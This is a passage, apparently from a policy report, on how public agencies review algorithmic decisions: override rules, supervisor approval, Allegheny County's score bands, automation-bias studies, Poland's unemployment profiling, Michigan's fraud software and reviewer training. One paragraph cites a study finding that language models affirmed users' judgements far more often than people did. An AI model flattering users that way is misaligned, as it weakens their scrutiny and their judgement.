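Caseworkers' choices varied with the supply of places. When the tree predicted transitional housing, they were less likely to send the household to a shelter instead if more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds were 19 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in departures (about four). The odds of an override in either direction were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Override rates tended to be higher in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in later months.

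This is consistent with officials rationing overrides, but it is weak evidence for the model. Caseworkers had no fixed budget of overrides, and they would have used transitional housing more when places opened up anyway. Households that had waited over the weekend may have had more unusual needs, which could explain the Monday result. Some of the apparent overrides were probably cases where the tree's prediction of the usual practice was wrong. The records also don't show how much each household gained, so we can't tell whether caseworkers saved their overrides for the right people, or whether the overrides helped at all.

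### Listed reasons and written reasons

An agency can limit the grounds for overrides instead of how many reviewers make. Under the Oregon Department of Corrections' *Oregon Administrative Rules*, an officer can raise or lower a person's supervision level for reasons on a closed list. These include risk factors found by certain other assessments, a written agency policy, and the person being unavailable because they are in custody or hospital. The officer must choose the single most appropriate category and add a comment.

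A list of permitted reasons makes overrides easy to compare. The agency can check how often overrides on each ground turn out to be right, and drop the grounds on which most are wrong. But reviewers with a good reason that isn't on the list have to either give up the override or record it under the nearest category, which makes the agency's data on that category misleading.

The list can also contain a bad rule. Nearly half of the federal probation overrides were for people convicted of sex offences, a ground that judicial policy specifically allowed. Officers moved 93 percent of these people to the highest level, whatever their original risk. The adjusted levels ranked people correctly only 51 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the tool. When officers overrode for reasons of their own, accuracy fell much less, from 67 to 63 percent. Treating a whole category of people alike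 therefore reduced accuracy more than individual judgement did. The federal courts have since changed the policy to require a thorough background investigation before officers assign a level to someone convicted of a sex offence.

Officers had to write a full justification for these other overrides. The most common reason was drug or alcohol problems, which the tool had already counted. More than half of the reasons repeated something in the score, such as criminal history or trouble with employment. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. An officer who thinks the tool gives drug use too little weight may be right, but the agency should then correct the weight for everyone. Otherwise, two people with the same drug problem will get different levels because they have different officers.

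A better form would have reviewers state what information they have that the system lacked, and where it came from. The software could show whether that information is already one of its inputs. This would have suited the better bail judges, who seemed to gain from information outside the algorithm, and challenged many of the probation officers' reasons.

Writing reasons takes time, even when the reasons are good. If an override takes 20 minutes to justify and agreement takes one click, a busy reviewer has an incentive to agree. An agency can make the burden more even by also requiring reasons for a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accept.

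### A supervisor's signature

Many agencies let a reviewer propose an override but require someone more senior to approve it. In California, the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) requires an officer to email a justification to a supervisor, who approves and records the change. Oregon lets each county decide whether a supervisor has to approve overrides.

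The value of a second signature depends on how well the supervisor can tell good overrides from bad ones. Suppose supervisors block half of the false overrides and one in ten of the correct ones. Reviewer A, who made 480 correct overrides and 184 false ones, would be left with 432 and 92, and total errors would fall from 504 to 460. Reviewer B, who made 240 correct overrides and 424 false ones, would be left with 216 and 212, and errors would fall from 984 to 796, about the same as the 800 the system makes without any review. Supervisors would have to read 664 requests from each reviewer, but would prevent 188 errors in B's cases and only 44 in A's.

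In practice, supervisors may not be so discerning. A supervisor had to approve every federal probation override, yet officers still changed more than a tenth of all risk levels, and these changes mostly made the predictions worse. We can't tell from the study how much worse the overrides would have been without this check. But a supervisor who reads only the officer's account has little basis for rejecting an override, and one who shares the officer's fear of leaving a dangerous person unwatched may not want to.

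A second signature also doesn't catch misses, because the supervisor never sees the wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted. To catch them, the agency could mix some accepted cases in with the proposed overrides it sends to supervisors, without showing which are which.

### Overrides in one direction only

An agency may allow overrides in only one direction, towards leniency or towards caution. This can make sense because, as the earlier arithmetic shows, an override has to be right less often when the error it corrects is more harmful. A rule that allowed only lenient overrides would have stopped about 99 percent of the overrides in federal probation. If the Georgia results are right, lenient overrides there freed officers' time without a detectable rise in new arrests.

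A rule that only lets officials reduce supervision prevents them from responding when the system misses a real danger. A parole officer who learns that someone has threatened a former partner needs to be able to tighten supervision that day, whatever the score. Under a caution-only rule, officials can add people to the most intensive level but never take anyone out, so the level fills up and each person in it gets less attention. Either rule might also tempt officers to adjust their answers to the tool's questions, since they could no longer openly override the score in the direction the rule forbids.

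A less rigid version allows changes in both directions but makes one harder. A probation department could let officers lower a risk level on their own but require a supervisor's approval to raise it, except when a threat is urgent.

### Allegheny County's score bands

Another approach is to let the score itself determine how much latitude the reviewer has, as Allegheny County does with its Family Screening Tool. Before the county had the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's Department of Human Services. The county now uses these bands:

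| Score and children's ages | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | Selects an investigation by default |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | Selects no investigation by default |
| All other combinations | Shows the score and leaves the choice open |

In the top and bottom bands, staff see the name of the protocol instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly.

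The county used to call an investigation at the highest scores "mandatory", but an early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these investigations. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the label only made an investigation the default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed that default 61 percent of the time.

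Even a default that staff often reject can change decisions. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared the 17 months after the county adopted a new version of the tool in 2019 with a period before it had any tool. The share of children whose cases staff chose to investigate rose by about 2 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came from the high-risk protocol. But the county had changed other policies in the meantime, and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, so the evaluation could not isolate the tool's effect.

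Bands match how the Douglas County teams in Eiermann and colleagues' study worked, since those teams paid attention mainly to extreme scores. Bands also concentrate staff time on reports where the score gives little guidance.

Score bands are weakest at their boundaries. A family scoring 18 gets a default investigation while a family scoring 17 gets an open decision, even though their risks may be almost the same. A small error in the records can move a family from one band to another. Some staff will also accept a default because rejecting it is more trouble. A few Allegheny screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. Accepting a default is most worrying in the low-risk band, because if nobody visits the family, the agency may not discover its mistake until a child is hurt. The county reduces that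 danger by excluding families with a child under 7 from that band.

### Different latitude for different reviewers

The signature example suggests that agencies should set different rules for different reviewers. If A's overrides mostly help and B's mostly do harm, A could override alone while B would need approval. The bail study supports this in principle, since judges who did well in earlier cases tended to do well in later ones.

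It is hard to tell from a small sample which reviewers override well. A reviewer whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of getting fewer than half of 20 overrides right. With 100 overrides the chance falls to about one in 60, but a reviewer who overrides as often as A would need about 1,500 cases to reach 100. By then the developers may have changed the system, and the old record may no longer be a good guide.

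Reviewers whose latitude depends on their record will also try to protect it. They can keep their precision high by overriding only the most obvious errors, so the agency should also measure the errors they miss. If B can't override alone, a claimant with an unusual problem may do worse because B got the file. The agency can avoid this by letting every reviewer propose overrides and sending proposals from those with weak or short records to a colleague with a strong one. This would limit B's power to make mistakes while giving the claimant nearly the same chance of a correction.

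### When the system fails in many cases at once

The main objection to caps is that they are most restrictive when overrides are most needed. Suppose a system normally gets 2 percent of cases wrong, and the agency caps overrides at 4 percent, the upper limit worked out above. An office with 1,000 cases a month can then make 40 overrides. One month, a faulty software update produces 200 wrong outputs, and reviewers recognise 150 of them. Under the cap, they can correct 40 and must leave 110 known errors uncorrected. If they ignore the cap and correct all 150, their override rate is 15 percent, and a manager who looks only at that figure will think they have become reckless.

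When a technical fault caused staff in Allegheny County to see incorrect scores, they were free to depart from them. A strict cap on departures could have stopped them from doing so in some cases.

One reply is an emergency route. Reviewers who think that several wrong outputs have the same cause would report them together, and a manager with no case targets would have to respond within a day. If the fault looked real, the manager would suspend the cap for the affected cases, and overrides that corrected the fault wouldn't count towards anyone's record. If the fault was serious, the manager would suspend the system. The agency could keep paying claims that the system had approved while officials checked its refusals and debt demands by hand.

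The agency should not rely entirely on reviewers to report problems, because software can alert the manager automatically when everyone's override rate jumps in the same week for the same reason. The system is the more likely cause of a jump like that, whereas a jump in one person's rate may well be due to that person. Minnesota's draft would start an investigation when overrides become too common, but it focuses on how staff use them. A better policy would check the tool at the same time.

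Reviewers might use an emergency route to escape a cap they dislike, so someone should audit a sample of the overrides made while the cap is suspended. Managers with a backlog may also be slow to stop a system that clears cases quickly. The route works only if someone can see that the outputs are wrong. It might have helped the nurses in Arkansas, but it would have done little about Robodebt as long as officials accepted income averaging.

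## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

Emergency routes and ordinary review both work only if reviewers notice wrong outputs and are willing to say so. A caseworker who approves a computer's mistaken refusal of a disability benefit may have assumed that the computer was right. She may have had doubts about the applicant that the refusal seemed to confirm. Or she may have seen the mistake and let it stand because she had 40 files left and her manager dislikes overrides. The log records the same click in all three cases, but they need different remedies, because a course on the limits of computers would not reduce her workload.

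Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) points out in *How Context Matters* that research on over-reliance on automated systems has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise these systems.

### Trusting the system over the evidence

Psychologists described automation bias in the 1990s, largely from experiments with simulated flying tasks. They distinguished errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. A benefits reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a debt that the payslips in the file disprove, and an error of omission by failing to open a suspicious file because the software did not flag it.

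It can be reasonable for reviewers to check less closely. If a system is right 99 times in 100, most checks find no error, and reviewers turn their attention to other work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe how this can become "learned carelessness", where people check less and less because nothing bad has happened for a while.

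Experts can also be misled by wrong outputs. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82 percent to less than half.

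In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people making public-sector decisions follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 people and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about them. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments.

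The experiments are good evidence that Dutch civil servants don't defer to a computer's advice more than to a colleague's. They are weaker evidence that civil servants would catch a computer's mistakes, because they compared responses to the same advice from two sources. If half of all reviewers would accept a wrong prediction whether it came from a computer or a colleague, the comparison would show no automation bias, but half the wrong predictions would still stand.

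### Believing the outputs that fit

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow mainly the outputs that fit one's beliefs. In their second experiment, they varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the low predicted performance. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

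The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without a comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The alertness may also have worn off since.

Other evidence from officials suggests selective adherence. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional judgement. An officer who knows a neighbourhood may be right to doubt advice that contradicts that knowledge. But when the officer and the system make the same mistake, their agreement seems to confirm it.

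The pattern also appears in real decisions. A reform in Kentucky gave bail judges a recommended default based on risk scores. The recommendation made judges more lenient in marginal cases, but it did not help everyone equally. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), summarizing Albright's study of the reform, reports that judges set harsher terms than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

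An agency that measures only the overall share of errors its reviewers correct (*h*) cannot tell whether they correct errors equally often for different groups. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people, 50 from each of two ethnic groups. One reviewer corrects 25 refusals in each group. Another corrects 40 in one group and 10 in the other. *h* is 50 percent for both reviewers, but the second leaves four times as many people wrongly refused in one group as in the other. To detect this difference, the agency has to calculate *h* and *f* separately for each group, which requires many more test cases.

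### Monitors who left the largest errors alone

People can also fail to correct a system even when they try quite hard. For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in 2021 with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test (a student at 70 did better than 70 percent of those who took it). Each participant worked through 20 short profiles, with facts such as the student's favourite subject, region and family background, and earned more for accurate predictions.

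A statistical model or another person supplied a prediction for each profile. Participants knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 points on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to accept the prediction they received, while the other 184 could change it.

Participants who could change the prediction did so 63 percent of the time, so they were hardly approving it as a formality. But their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 for participants who had no choice. They were just as likely to change the model's predictions as another person's, but they made slightly smaller changes to the model's. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as a mild automation bias.

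The monitors corrected the predictions that most needed it less often and by less. They changed 60 percent of predictions that were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64 percent of those with smaller errors. Their changes to the badly wrong predictions averaged 9.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the others. Even in the right direction, a 9.6-point change would have left most of the error uncorrected.

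Carelessness is probably not the main explanation. The monitors were given the same facts as the model, and the largest errors presumably involved students whose results did not fit their profiles, such as a keen mathematician from a well-off family who did badly. Even a more diligent monitor would have found nothing on the screen to show that the prediction was wrong. Participants also got no feedback on their accuracy, so they had no chance to learn. When Sele and Chugunova asked how often a person should monitor important algorithmic decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75.

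These were students doing an unfamiliar task, and the 0.6-point difference in accuracy was small. The finding is still relevant to agencies that give reviewers only the data the system has already used. The better bail judges and the Colorado caseworkers had other facts as well.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues tested whether a score sways experts who have other information. Their field experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, reflecting its predicted chance of admission. They also had recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the model did not have.

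Deliberately showing officers a misleadingly low score would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models using the same method, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. When the two scores differed, whether the officer saw the higher or the lower one therefore had nothing to do with the applicant's merits.

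Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.0 percent of those whose lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently produce larger differences in admissions.

Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions largely did not depend on which score they saw. The result rules out a large effect in absolute terms, but so few applicants were admitted that a modest effect would be hard to detect. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.2 percentage points to an increase of about 1.1, and an increase of 1.1 points on a base of 4.0% would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. Also, when the two scores differed, the average difference was only about two steps.

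The experiment measured whether a score influences officers' decisions. It could not show whether officers can recognise a wrong score, because neither model was known to be wrong about anyone. The setting also favoured independent judgement, since the university presented the score as a rough signal, did not use it as a threshold, and did not require officers to justify departing from it. Conditions are different for a benefits clerk who receives a finished decision with an "approve" button.

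### Ignoring good advice

Officials can also give an output too little weight, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments on it, which Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative.

Officials in government may more often trust a system too little than too much. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. Less often they ignored it, and they rarely just deferred to it. Interviews are a weak test of deference, because few professionals would say they simply follow a computer, and people may not know how much a number has influenced them. But records show that federal probation officers raised thousands of risk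 levels and made the predictions worse, which supports the view that some officials trust a system too little.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to rely on a system too much or too little. The earlier research they review also found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on a system too much. In their own study, Allegheny County staff departed from faulty scores even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

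Before trying to correct its reviewers, an agency needs to know whether they tend to approve wrong outputs or override right ones. If probation officers are already sceptical of a system, warning them about automation bias could easily lead them to override more outputs that were right.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions a person must meet before their supervision of a system can reduce harm. The person needs causal power, meaning that they can change the result, and epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the case and about what an intervention would do. They also need the self-control to stay attentive and carry out their decisions. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent harm and are not pursuing a conflicting goal.

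These four conditions come from philosophical analysis and a reading of research in psychology, law and computer science, not from an experiment. They are mainly useful for diagnosing failures of review. If a reviewer let a wrong output stand, at least one condition was probably missing or too weak, and the agency can try to find out which.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who has the first three is morally responsible for the result. It would then be unfair to blame a reviewer who had no real power to change a decision or no way of knowing it was wrong.

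### How an office takes these away

Managers can remove a reviewer's causal power without changing the software. The override button may work, but a supervisor may reverse every override or have made it known that nobody should use the button. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference. Very short deadlines can also remove causal power. If a payment goes out two minutes after the recommendation appears, a reviewer who needs ten minutes to find the error cannot stop it.

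Caseload mainly affects what the reviewer knows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer has 360 minutes a day to check outputs. A full check takes 12 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, while a quick look takes 2 minutes and catches 20 percent. The reviewer must clear every case, does as many full checks as time allows, and cannot tell in advance which cases need one.

| Cases a day | Full checks | Quick looks | Share of errors caught |
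|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 80% |
| 60 | 24 | 36 | 44% |
| 100 | 16 | 84 | 30% |
| 180 | 0 | 180 | 20% |

The reviewer's skill and attitude are the same in every row. If a manager raised the caseload from 30 to 60, the override rate would fall because reviewers were missing a larger share of the errors. The manager might wrongly conclude that the system had improved or that staff had come to trust it.

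Long hours and dull work weaken self-control, and people find it hard to stay attentive when almost every case is fine. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that undermine both attention and knowledge of the case. They also note that a reviewer in a badly designed job may override outputs just to feel needed.

Paperwork and targets affect reviewers' intentions. Suppose the office with 60 cases a day also requires a 20-minute report for each override. A full check takes 10 minutes longer than a quick look, so each report uses the extra time needed for two full checks. If the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, those two checks would have caught 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12 extra errors. The agency still benefits clearly, because it corrects one certain error and misses about an eighth of another. But a reviewer with a target for closed cases loses 20 minutes and gains nothing.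 Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report their overrides may let an output stand if they doubt they can explain their objection well.

Performance targets can also directly shape what reviewers aim for. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt staff issued debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. Better review could not have made income averaging lawful, but staff with the time and a reason to check might have noticed sooner that so many of the debts made no sense. Dutch managers similarly rewarded staff for finding fraud in childcare claims.

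Sterz and colleagues describe a related problem, role conflict, in which the person who is supposed to guard against the system's faults also has a job that those faults make easier. Their example is a recruiter who must choose the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. A caseworker who must both protect claimants and cut spending faces the same conflict whenever the system wrongly refuses someone.

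### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide what help each unemployed person could receive. Job centres had been trying to become more efficient since the financial crisis, and the government hoped that profiling would make their advice more individual. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the system scored people and divided them into three profiles. A clerk asked each person a fixed set of questions and entered the answers, which the software combined with facts such as age, education and work history. People in the first profile seemed ready for work and needed little support. Those in the second could get most kinds of help. Those in the third, whom the system rated furthest from employment, were excluded from many of the usual programmes.

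Polish clerks formally supervised the algorithm that profiled unemployed people, and they could change the profile it assigned. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This limits how many of the algorithm's errors they could have corrected. If it put 10 percent of people in the wrong profile, clerks corrected less than a tenth of those errors, even if every change was right.

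Clerks were short of time, feared how their supervisors would react, and often believed the computer was more objective than they were. Only the last of these reasons is automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska's 2025 framework, which draws on research into street-level bureaucracy and human–computer interaction, groups the influences on frontline oversight into policy, organisational, professional and technological ones. A study of these job centres demonstrates its use.

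The EDPS's account of the case has examples of each. On policy, clerks had no clear guidelines on when or how to override. Within the organisation, they had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks also had too little training to judge a profile with professional confidence. The way the technology presented its results made it hard for them to tell whether a profile suited the person concerned.

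Managers who prohibited overrides left clerks with none of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, so training would have achieved nothing in their offices. Clearer screens would have given clerks better access to the facts, but those with long queues would still have had little time to use them. The obstacles overlapped, which may be why so few changes got through.

The override rate may slightly understate how often clerks influenced results. They entered the answers that produced the profile, so a clerk who knew the system well could have adjusted those answers to influence the result without recording a change, as probation officers might do with a risk tool. This would have helped only people whose clerk was willing and able to do it.

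Clerks also had little chance of spotting some faults. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the legislation and the algorithm to decisions that officials made behind the scenes during its development. A clerk could compare a profile with the person but could hardly have known that the formula departed from the law.

Campaigners and the country's human rights commissioner challenged the system, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had needed a proper basis in statute to collect the data. The profiling ended in 2019. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, describes the campaign as a successful human rights intervention. The campaign achieved far more than the clerks' power to change individual profiles had.

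### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan used software that by default treated unemployed people as guilty of fraud, and the case allows a rare comparison between decisions made with and without officials. The state's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015, and Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum in 2018.

| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
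|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency could not defend its fraud findings for about 44,000 people or claims. The state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the sum, and it seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

The table does not establish that officials halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases at random. The cases that reached an official may have been different from the start, perhaps with stronger evidence of fraud. The table also leaves out everyone whom officials cleared, which changes what the 44 percent could mean.

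The published numbers do not show whether officials corrected most of the software's errors or none of them. Suppose the software was equally unreliable in both groups, so that out of every 100 suspected cases 85 were innocent and 15 guilty. If officials confirmed all 15 guilty cases, they would also have had to confirm about 12 innocent ones to produce an error rate of 44 percent (12 ÷ 27), and would have cleared the other 73. But if only 44 percent of the cases they received were wrong to begin with, officials could have produced the same error rate by confirming every case.

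Findings that involved an official were still wrong almost half the time. The software's method helps explain this. It could spread the earnings an employer reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual income across fortnights, and so make it seem that someone had worked while claiming benefit. An official who checked only the software's figures would find that they added up. To discover the mistake, the official needed weekly pay records or an explanation from the claimant, and the agency had cut its frontline staff. Officials lacked the epistemic access they needed to catch the error, whatever they thought of computers.

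### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Three recent proposals go beyond telling reviewers to be careful. The EDPS's 2025 paper recommends a set of checks on reviewers and changes to their working conditions. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), writing on behalf of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, make recommendations for American benefits agencies. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people. Much of this advice is sensible, but little of it has been tested in a public agency.

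The best direct evidence is about whether reviewers see the system's output before or after making their own judgement. The EDPS suggests that reviewers could record their own decision before the system reveals its output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced accuracy mainly when participants saw it before making their own judgement. The participants were not judges, and the cases had no consequences. Such experiments also don't capture the effect on workload, since a reviewer who decides every case from scratch saves the agency no time. In the office with 60 cases a day, a reviewer could do this properly for at most 24. The method is more realistic for a random sample of cases, or for decisions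 that could lead to someone losing their home.

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is indirect. Laboratory research and aviation studies link time pressure to over-reliance on automation, and the Polish case is consistent with this, but none of this evidence shows how many more errors a benefits office would catch if it halved the caseload. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving a randomly chosen group of reviewers fewer files for three months and comparing how many planted errors they and the other reviewers catch.

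The EDPS also recommends tests that keep reviewers alert, such as the planted weapons in airport X-ray images. Buser and colleagues' analysis of those tests did not compare officers who took them with officers who did not, so it did not show that taking them makes officers more attentive. There is good evidence that planted errors can measure reviewers' performance, but less evidence that they improve it.

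Having a second person check each important decision has a mixed record. In federal probation, supervisors approved every override, and the predictions still got worse. Two people who decide separately should do better than two who sign the same form, but they need twice the staff time and can still make the same mistake.

The EDPS also wants auditors to look for uncritical reliance, and cites VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That rate might be a sign of automation bias, but it would be appropriate if the system was correct 95 percent of the time and the officers overrode only its mistakes.

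The EDPS advises that reviewers should be able to override outputs without fear of their employer. It cites the Joint Research Centre's experiments, in which professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These experiments show that an employer's goals influence reviewers, but not how much protecting reviewers would improve their decisions. The Polish case supports the advice more directly, because the job centre's manager had prohibited overrides and it is hard to see how any other remedy could have worked. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people who expect to answer to others for their decisions show less automation bias. But reviewers who have to answer only for overrides have a reason to agree with the system, so the effect of accountability probably depends on whether they also have to answer for the outputs they accept.

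The EDPS also takes a broader approach from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would design institutions on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or mistaken. Agencies would justify each system in writing, rotate reviewers, make important decisions collectively and publish tests of how well oversight works. These ideas come from democratic theory, and their effects on error rates are unknown. Rotation could reduce reviewers' loyalty to the agency's habits, but it would also move them on just as they had learned to recognise the system's mistakes. The EDPS has since issued a checklist on human intervention, which DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* recommends to private companies too. An agency could satisfy a checklist even if its reviewers had too many cases to carry out the checks properly.

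Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that the little research that exists offers no concrete answers about which techniques suit benefits agencies, and that it is not clear what training reviewers need. They recommend dedicated staff with enough time and support to overturn decisions, and they want agencies to monitor whether their chosen methods work. Green (2022) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, arguing that agencies should show that people can supervise a system before relying on that supervision.

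Their first recommendation is to ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to involve benefit recipients in that decision. This rests on argument and on cases such as Arkansas and Michigan, but the cases support it strongly. When 85 percent of a system's fraud findings are wrong, an agency should stop using the system rather than look for better reviewers. Recipients could also have told the designers of Michigan's system that many claimants work irregular weeks.

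Banks makes the most general claim, that reviewers develop the ability to supervise a system through contact with colleagues, the system's developers and the people whom the decisions affect. A confident score or a fluent draft may discourage a reviewer from asking a colleague, even though colleagues' objections often expose mistakes. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did, and infers that professionals who rely on such systems may become less tolerant of criticism. The 49 percent figure measures only chatbots' behaviour, so the effect on officials' oversight is an inference.

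The Colorado trial did not test this, because all its caseworkers decided in teams. An agency could test it by randomly assigning half its reviewers to discuss doubtful files each morning, then comparing the errors each half misses.

Contacting claimants can help officials catch errors, because claimants often know the fact that the system got wrong. A Michigan official could have phoned an accused claimant, asked which weeks they had worked, and checked the answer with the employer before deciding that the claim was fraudulent.

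## Training reviewers and choosing what they see

An official who phones an accused claimant has to know what to ask. In Michigan, few officials would have thought to ask which weeks someone had worked unless they knew that the software averaged earnings. Training can teach reviewers such details. The agency also chooses what they see on screen, which can make an error easier or harder to notice.

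### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A caseworker who reviews automated decisions about an income-tested benefit needs to know what the software measures and what it leaves out. Suppose the software reads each household's monthly earnings from tax records, applies the income limit and proposes to grant or refuse the benefit. It counts the pay an employer reported in March but has no record of when the person did the work. A caseworker who knows this will look again at a refusal that follows one unusually large payment, because the money may be back pay.

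The caseworker also has to recognise cases the designers did not provide for, such as a self-employed claimant whom no employer reports on, or someone who arrived from abroad last month. She has to do this from the facts, because the output for these people looks like any other.

Sometimes a reviewer will have information from outside the software, such as a letter from an employer. She has to judge whether it is reliable, whether it is legally relevant and whether the software has already counted it. Federal probation officers often raised people's risk levels for drug problems that their tool had already scored.

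A reviewer who overrides the system's decision has to write a reason that someone else can check. A colleague can learn almost nothing from "Income wrong", but if the reviewer writes "The employer's letter of 3 May shows that 900 euros of the March payment was wages for January and February", the colleague has the fact and its source and can look up the rule on back pay.

A caseworker should also report errors that are likely to recur. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish correcting single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which developers watch results across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. The caseworker can't recode how the system treats back pay, but she may be the first to see that it is wrong. She needs to know whom to tell and what to send, such as the file numbers and the feature the files share.

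### A training plan for a benefits reviewer

The plan below is for training a new reviewer in these skills. All its figures are illustrative, including the software's assumed error rate of 8 percent.

| When | What the trainee does | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Decides 15 closed cases by hand, then sees the software's output | A trainer goes through each case |
| Days 4–8 | Reviews the output in 100 closed cases, 25 of them wrong | After every case |
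| Days 9–10 | Reviews the output in 50 closed cases, 4 of them wrong | At the end of each day |
| Months 1–3 | Reviews 600 live files and 40 planted errors, while a colleague checks every override | Every month |
| End of month 3 | Takes a test based on the three months' results | Wider latitude, or more supervised practice |

A panel of experienced officials settles the right answer to each practice case beforehand. If the panel cannot agree on a case, trainees can discuss it, but it should not count towards a score. The wrong outputs should include different kinds of fault, such as mishandled back pay, a job that ended but is still on record, and a mistake in the claimant's favour. Some of the right outputs should look wrong, so that trainees also practise leaving a correct refusal alone. For example, a refusal might rest on a large March payment that turns out to be a bonus for work done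 in March.

The share of training files with errors falls from 25 percent to 8 percent. Trainees need plenty of errors to learn from, but if they came to expect one in every four files, they might override too readily in real work. They also need feedback on both kinds of mistake. The trainer shows them which document contradicted an output they wrongly accepted, or why an output they wrongly overrode was right. A trainee who heard only about misses would probably learn to override more often.

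Classroom results can make a trainee look better than she is. Suppose she catches 70 percent of wrong outputs and overrides 5 percent of right ones. In the 100 practice cases, about 82 percent of her overrides would be right. In live work, where errors are rarer, the same rates would mean that only 55 percent of her overrides were right.

The test therefore uses the three months of live work. The planted errors show how many wrong outputs the trainee catches, and the colleague's checks show how many right ones she overrides. (The agency has to withdraw each planted output before it affects a claimant.) Here are the results of two trainees, C and D, who each reviewed about 552 right outputs among their 600 live files:

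| | Trainee C | Trainee D |
|---|---|---|
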